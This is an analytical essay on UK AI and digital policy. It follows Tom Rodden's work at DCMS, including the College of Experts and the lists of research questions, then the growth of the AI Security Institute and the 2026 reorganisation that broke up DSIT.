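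The Hub held its second global summit in Glasgow in March 2026, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026). In June, Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government had launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing. That autumn, NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, and Rodden's successor at DCMS publicised the request. Crick (2026) pointed out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a good result on one dataset may not show how a system will perform in a buyer's own workplace.

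The Hub has made standards easier to find, but it has no power to choose between them or merge them, so a company may still have to decide which guidelines matter. Rodden had asked only for "some degree" of coordination, which the government delivered.

### Fairness, speed and catastrophic risk

In the article, Rodden called the second pillar "fairness". Its title in the strategy and his own slides is "Ensuring AI benefits all sectors and regions", so the word may have been an aside in the talk or an editor's summary. It changes the aim considerably, because he said that benefits should reach every sector and region "equally", while the government had promised mainly to encourage adoption. If every region used AI but most of the profits went to a few companies in London or California, that would arguably meet the strategy's aim but not Rodden's version of it.

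He also asked for speed and public trust without saying which should take priority when they conflict. A hospital, for example, might have to choose between using a diagnostic system now and first spending a year testing it on patients from different backgrounds. His advice not to slow down favours using it now, but his concern for trust and diversity favours testing it first. Clement-Jones's view that regulation can help innovation may be right over the long run, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to wait. Rodden's slides describe a regulatory model that "balances innovation and risk", without specifying which should take priority. He may not have felt free to answer that question in public while the white paper was still unpublished.

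Neither the article nor Elliott's summary of Rodden's talk mentions loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk. The slides come closest, with a line about preparing for the "(positive and negative) externalities" of widespread AI, meaning its effects on people who did not choose to use it. Their governance page leaves out the strategy's two actions on long-term risk. The other speakers said little about these risks either. Hall wanted "a very close eye" kept on increasingly intelligent systems, but she was concerned with their effects on society, and the panel discussed treaties only for military AI.

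The date of the talk partly excuses Rodden's omission of non-aligned AGI, because ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. But the government had written about the danger five months before the talk, in the document he was there to explain. A short talk about delivery had to omit something, so the omission does not show that he dismissed the danger. It suggests that he did not consider addressing it one of the main tasks in carrying out the strategy.

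### UK policy after 2023

That part of the strategy soon became much more important. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, ChatGPT increased fears that light regulation by existing bodies would not be enough. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of the most advanced models, and held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The government did not regulate the development of those models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not acted by July 2025.

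*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Rodden did not anticipate a body of this kind in his talk.

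Later governments took up several of his other themes. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 continued the push for investment, and ministers have since backed AI companies through the British Business Bank. Assurance has grown into a policy area of its own, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). This is not evidence of his influence, since most of the ideas were already in the Roadmap or the strategy before he spoke.

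Progress on small firms and on "whose AI do we want?" is more doubtful. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former member of the AI Council, gave evidence to MPs in April 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He wanted small companies to help solve problems in health, social care and education, but saw no sign of it yet. He also complained that people with an interest in selling AI dominated the advice reaching ministers, and that announcements were mostly deals with large technology companies. Lawrence is one critic, but his complaint suggests that Rodden's question is now about who owns and sells AI as much as who builds it.

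Rodden's warning about companies as superpowers has held up best. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines. In October 2026 the prime minister's Council for Science and Technology called for a plan for AI sovereignty, broadly the ability to control the AI the country relies on. The council warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

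## The expert network Rodden's office built and the break-up of the department

Nottingham announced five duties for Rodden in 2018. Building a network of scientific expertise is the one with the clearest published results. His office set up the College of Experts in 2021, rewrote the department's list of research questions and helped to run a small research fund. In February 2023, the department lost responsibility for data and AI policy, the subjects closest to Rodden's own work.

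### The College of Experts

The College is a pool of outside specialists whom DCMS officials can consult on specific problems, whereas the older Science Advisory Council met as a committee. DCMS explained in the College's terms of reference how it chose the members. It advertised openly on the Civil Service Jobs website and invited nominations from groups that its directorates had suggested. Officials then listed the people they wished to appoint. Rodden, as CSA, reviewed the list with the director of analysis and representatives from across the department, and they could challenge the choices.

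The first intake had 49 members according to Elizabeth Lomas's *Developing Areas of Research Interest with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* and the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *University and Futures Institute colleagues join UK Government...*, but 48 according to DCMS's page about the CSA's office. Perhaps one person left.

Each member volunteered about five days a year, or about 245 days across all 49 members. That is little more than one full-time official works in a year, and it had to cover subjects from gambling to digital infrastructure. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. They had to declare any conflict of interest and withdraw from discussions that touched on it.

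The most important rule was that members supplied evidence and technical knowledge, and the department decided how to use it. For example, a member might tell officials how often a method of checking ages online makes mistakes, but would not decide whether websites had to use it. The rule spares members the blame for decisions they did not make. It also makes their influence hard to trace, because a policy paper need not mention the advice behind it.

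Lomas, who worked in Rodden's team, described the College as a "critical friend" with which officials could talk "freely and frankly" before they approached anyone else. She wrote that civil servants could find universities as daunting as academics found government, and often worried that academics would leak their remarks to the press, although this had rarely happened.

DCMS also promised to try to publish notes of the College's work stream meetings, in which members dealt with a specific task, and to tell members how it would use their input. It does not seem to have published any notes. The College's page has the terms of reference and a register of members' interests, which the original terms said would circulate only inside the department, but no record of a meeting. DCMS has therefore disclosed more than it promised about who the members are, but less about what they advised. Publishing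 notes was always going to be difficult to combine with frank private discussion, and a quick call between an official and a professor would not have produced notes in any case.

Several members of the first College worked on data or AI. The Edinburgh Futures Institute named four from its university: Melissa Terras, a professor of digital cultural heritage; Ewa Luger, now a professor of human-data interaction; Mark Parsons, director of the EPCC supercomputing centre; and Orian Brook, a social scientist. The institute expected them to advise on big data, data analytics and digitisation. An early register, DCMS's *College of Experts Conflicts of Interests*, also lists Lizzie Coles-Kemp, who studies information security, and Kate Dommett, who was researching online political advertising.

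These people could have given useful advice on the two strategies, but the College's terms of reference date from November 2021, fourteen months after the National Data Strategy and two months after the National AI Strategy. Officials could still have consulted members about the changes to data protection law or the white paper on AI regulation, but no published document shows whether they did.

The best-documented use of the College's advice concerns the creative industries. Jonathan Sapsed, a College member and professor of innovation and entrepreneurship, said in Newcastle University's *DCMS Launches College of Experts to Strengthen Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2025) that he had been able to "inform the research agenda" for the Creative Industries Sector Vision, the government's 2023 plan for businesses such as film, music and games. His account is specific about who advised and on what,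 but it comes from his employer's press release and describes influence on a research agenda rather than on a policy decision.

### The list of research questions

The College was also meant to help with the department's list of Areas of Research Interest (ARIs). Government departments began publishing these lists in 2017, after a review of the research councils by the geneticist Paul Nurse, according to the Heritage Science Forum's *Briefing Note Updated Areas of Research Interest 2026* (2026). Departments publish them so that researchers can see what officials need and send existing studies or design new ones.

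DCMS published its first list that May, eight months before Rodden arrived (DCMS, 2018). Some of its intended readers criticised it for requesting research that already existed. Arts Professional reported that senior arts researchers thought the list showed limited awareness of the existing literature and a "lack of institutional memory".

Rodden's office took on Lomas to prepare a new list. She was an academic in information governance at University College London and a former civil servant, and she came through CAPE, a programme that places academics in government. In CAPE's announcement, Rodden said that DCMS had "rapidly grown in size and scope" and that he wanted the research it drew on to reflect this growth. He also hoped the list would help the department communicate with researchers and "encourage positive engagement with the science world". Much of the department's growth had been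 in digital policy, though Rodden did not mention data or AI when describing these aims.

Each of the department's policy and analysis teams first had to set out where it lacked evidence. Lomas then helped them turn these gaps into questions that a researcher could investigate. This was difficult because an official's problem often combines two conflicting aims. Her example was how to increase tourism while meeting environmental targets.

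The teams then tested their drafts in workshops with the College, DCMS-funded public bodies and selected outside groups. At one workshop, academics from Queen's University Belfast said the department's wording did not match the terms researchers use. They suggested changing some questions so that researchers could use a wider range of methods to answer them. They also reminded officials that digital technology does not solve every problem, and supported work to stop digital services from excluding people. After a second round of workshops on the revised questions, the teams and the CSA were to condense the results into a single document.

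The procedure gave Rodden's office influence over how the department framed its questions, though the policy teams supplied the subjects. It also let outsiders object before publication, which might have reduced criticism of the 2018 list.

Lomas acknowledged that DCMS "did not fully evaluate" how many outsiders had responded to that list or how officials had used the research they received. DCMS was therefore rewriting the list without knowing whether the first version had improved any policies. For the new version, Lomas hoped to record who took part, how much research they submitted, how good it was and whether anyone used it.

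She planned to publish the list in the autumn of 2022, when the department was going through efficiency reviews and political changes, but it did not appear until 2023. That February, DCMS handed much of its digital work to a new department, so some of the questions its teams had spent months refining were now more useful to that department.

### Research money and links with other departments

The CSA's office also had some money for research. The R&D Science and Analysis Programme, the fund of up to £8.3 million that began in 2022/23, averaged at most about £2.8 million a year. It was for long-term and experimental research and for questions that cut across several policy areas, work that a team facing an urgent decision is unlikely to fund. The programme was to rely on researchers with expertise in the subjects on the ARI list.

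For quicker answers, the CSA's team could commission academics to review existing evidence. DCMS lists four pieces of work under this heading, covering cities that had failed to win the UK City of Culture title, the effect of arts programmes on youth crime, gambling with "skins" (decorative items from video games), and the effect of changes in council funding on small and medium-sized heritage organisations. None is about data protection or AI policy. DCMS added at least three of them to the page after first publishing it, so some may date from after Rodden's term.

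The office also hosted visiting academics. One of them, Susan Oman, wrote a review of digital culture with recommendations for policy and research.

There is little public record of Rodden's work across government beyond the Council for Science and Technology meeting and the Events Research Programme. When Lomas joined, Rodden said he was "deeply supportive" of sharing what DCMS learned with "my fellow CSAs", but there is no public account of what he passed on or whether another department changed its practice as a result.

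### DCMS without "Digital"

The government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business department and DCMS (DSIT, 2026). Digital, data and AI policy moved to the new department, but Rodden, a computer scientist, stayed at DCMS for another seven months, until September. DSIT began to build its own links with researchers and issued a separate list of areas of research interest in February 2024 (DSIT, 2024).

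DCMS replaced Rodden with another specialist in digital technology, Tom Crick, then a professor at Swansea University, who announced the move in November 2023. In *New job*, Crick described academic work on how digital and data-driven technologies affect institutions, citizens and public services, and still counted "digital technologies" as part of the department's portfolio. In a sense this was right, since museums, broadcasters and betting companies all depend on them, but another department was now responsible for personal data law and the national plan for AI.

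Crick kept the College going and enlarged it. In July 2025 DCMS announced a renewed membership of 58. The current list includes Terras, Luger, Brook, Coles-Kemp, Dommett and Sapsed, but not Parsons. Other members with relevant expertise include Kalina Bontcheva, who works on the computer analysis of text; David Zendle, the director of the Smart Data Donation Service; and Oman, now a lecturer in data, AI and society. Sapsed said he was advising on how AI affects organisations and jobs. The College thus continued to deal with AI after DCMS lost responsibility for AI policy, mostly by considering its effects on the industries the department oversaw.

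The third ARI list, published on 26 May 2026, took the same approach. DCMS (2026) arranged its questions in eight groups, one of which covers the creative industries, and AI only "as it relates to the creative industries". AI and digital technologies also form one of ten themes that run through the whole list. In a blog post, Crick (2026) gave examples such as how AI changes creative work, who owns the results and whether people can trust what they see online. Lomas, who had carried out the method for Rodden's office and was by now a professor, was still advising on the list, which helped the method survive in part.

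Crick wrote that such documents "only matter if they are used", but gave no figures for the use of the 2023 list. Eight years after the first list, nobody had published the kind of evidence Lomas had hoped to collect. DCMS did provide a survey form on which researchers could say which question their evidence addressed, what they had found and whether the result would apply elsewhere. This should make any future evaluation easier.

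### The 2026 reorganisation

The new list was out of date within two months. On 21 July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work among three departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published the next day, set out the terms:

- **The Cabinet Office** took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce would sit beside it in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
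- **DCMS** took telecoms, online safety, disinformation, digital identity and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and improves online public services.
- **The business department** took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Penketh noted in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, that DCMS also got back the word "Digital", which had been in its name from July 2017 to February 2023.

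The Cabinet Office's summary did not mention data policy. On 24 July, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (Information Matters, 2026) pointed out that the government had not said where data policy would go. An indirect answer came five days later, when *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that DCMS had taken over a planned review of how the data protection regulator was run. DCMS would therefore again have a say over the regulator, an arrangement medConfidential had objected to in 2020.

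Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force, made the main argument against this division in *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026). She wrote that AI is a statistical technology, so its results depend on the quality of the data behind it and on the rules for using that data. In her example, a hospital removes patients' names from medical records, but a powerful model may still find patterns that identify them. Whether the records are safe to share depends on which models people will use on them and in what setting. With data policy in one department and AI policy in two others, no single department can settle that question.

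Dunlop raised a related objection in the Institute for Government's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, arguing that DSIT had been able to consider AI "in the round", together with the technology it runs on and the government's own digital services. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would work across the Cabinet Office and the business department, but GDS and the government's AI incubator would be in neither.

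Ministers had already given their reasons. In a statement to Parliament on 21 July, Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and that the change would put them where they could have the most effect. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, told Civil Service World that embedding technology policy across government "has merit" but could also lead to fragmented delivery (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). DSIT also suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress, according to the policy analyst Gavin Freeguard, quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

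Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state for details, and they replied on 8 September. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), it was still not settled after seven weeks which departments would handle a few policy areas. Their reply confirmed that the Cabinet Office led on overall AI strategy, while the business department kept some responsibility for AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. This made it clearer who was in charge of AI, but Phillips worried about the connection between AI and data.

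The dispute over Article 22 is a good test of her argument. When DCMS considered removing the article in 2021 to encourage the use of AI, it ran data policy and shared the Office for AI, so it had officials on both sides of the question. Now DCMS would presumably draft such a change, while the Cabinet Office ran the AI strategy it was meant to help. Departments can work together, and having both subjects in DCMS did not prevent a proposal that most respondents opposed. But coordination takes time, and Ball quoted an unnamed consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

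Dunlop described most of the reorganisation as a return to the arrangements before DSIT. This is less true of DCMS, which gained GDS, part of the Cabinet Office in Rodden's time, but did not recover its share of AI strategy. Ball noted that GDS had relied on the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments to comply, and called DCMS "traditionally a minnow". The Tony Blair Institute had made a similar complaint about the National Data Strategy, which depended on departments that DCMS could not command. But Dunlop pointed out that GDS had also struggled inside the Cabinet Office, which suggests that a stronger department would not have been enough.

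Crick's brief is therefore broader than it was before July 2026, but it still covers less of AI policy than Rodden's did. The College already has several specialists in data and digital technology, and its original terms included a yearly review of members against the department's priorities. The research list needs more work, since none of its eight groups is devoted to data protection, telecoms or online safety.
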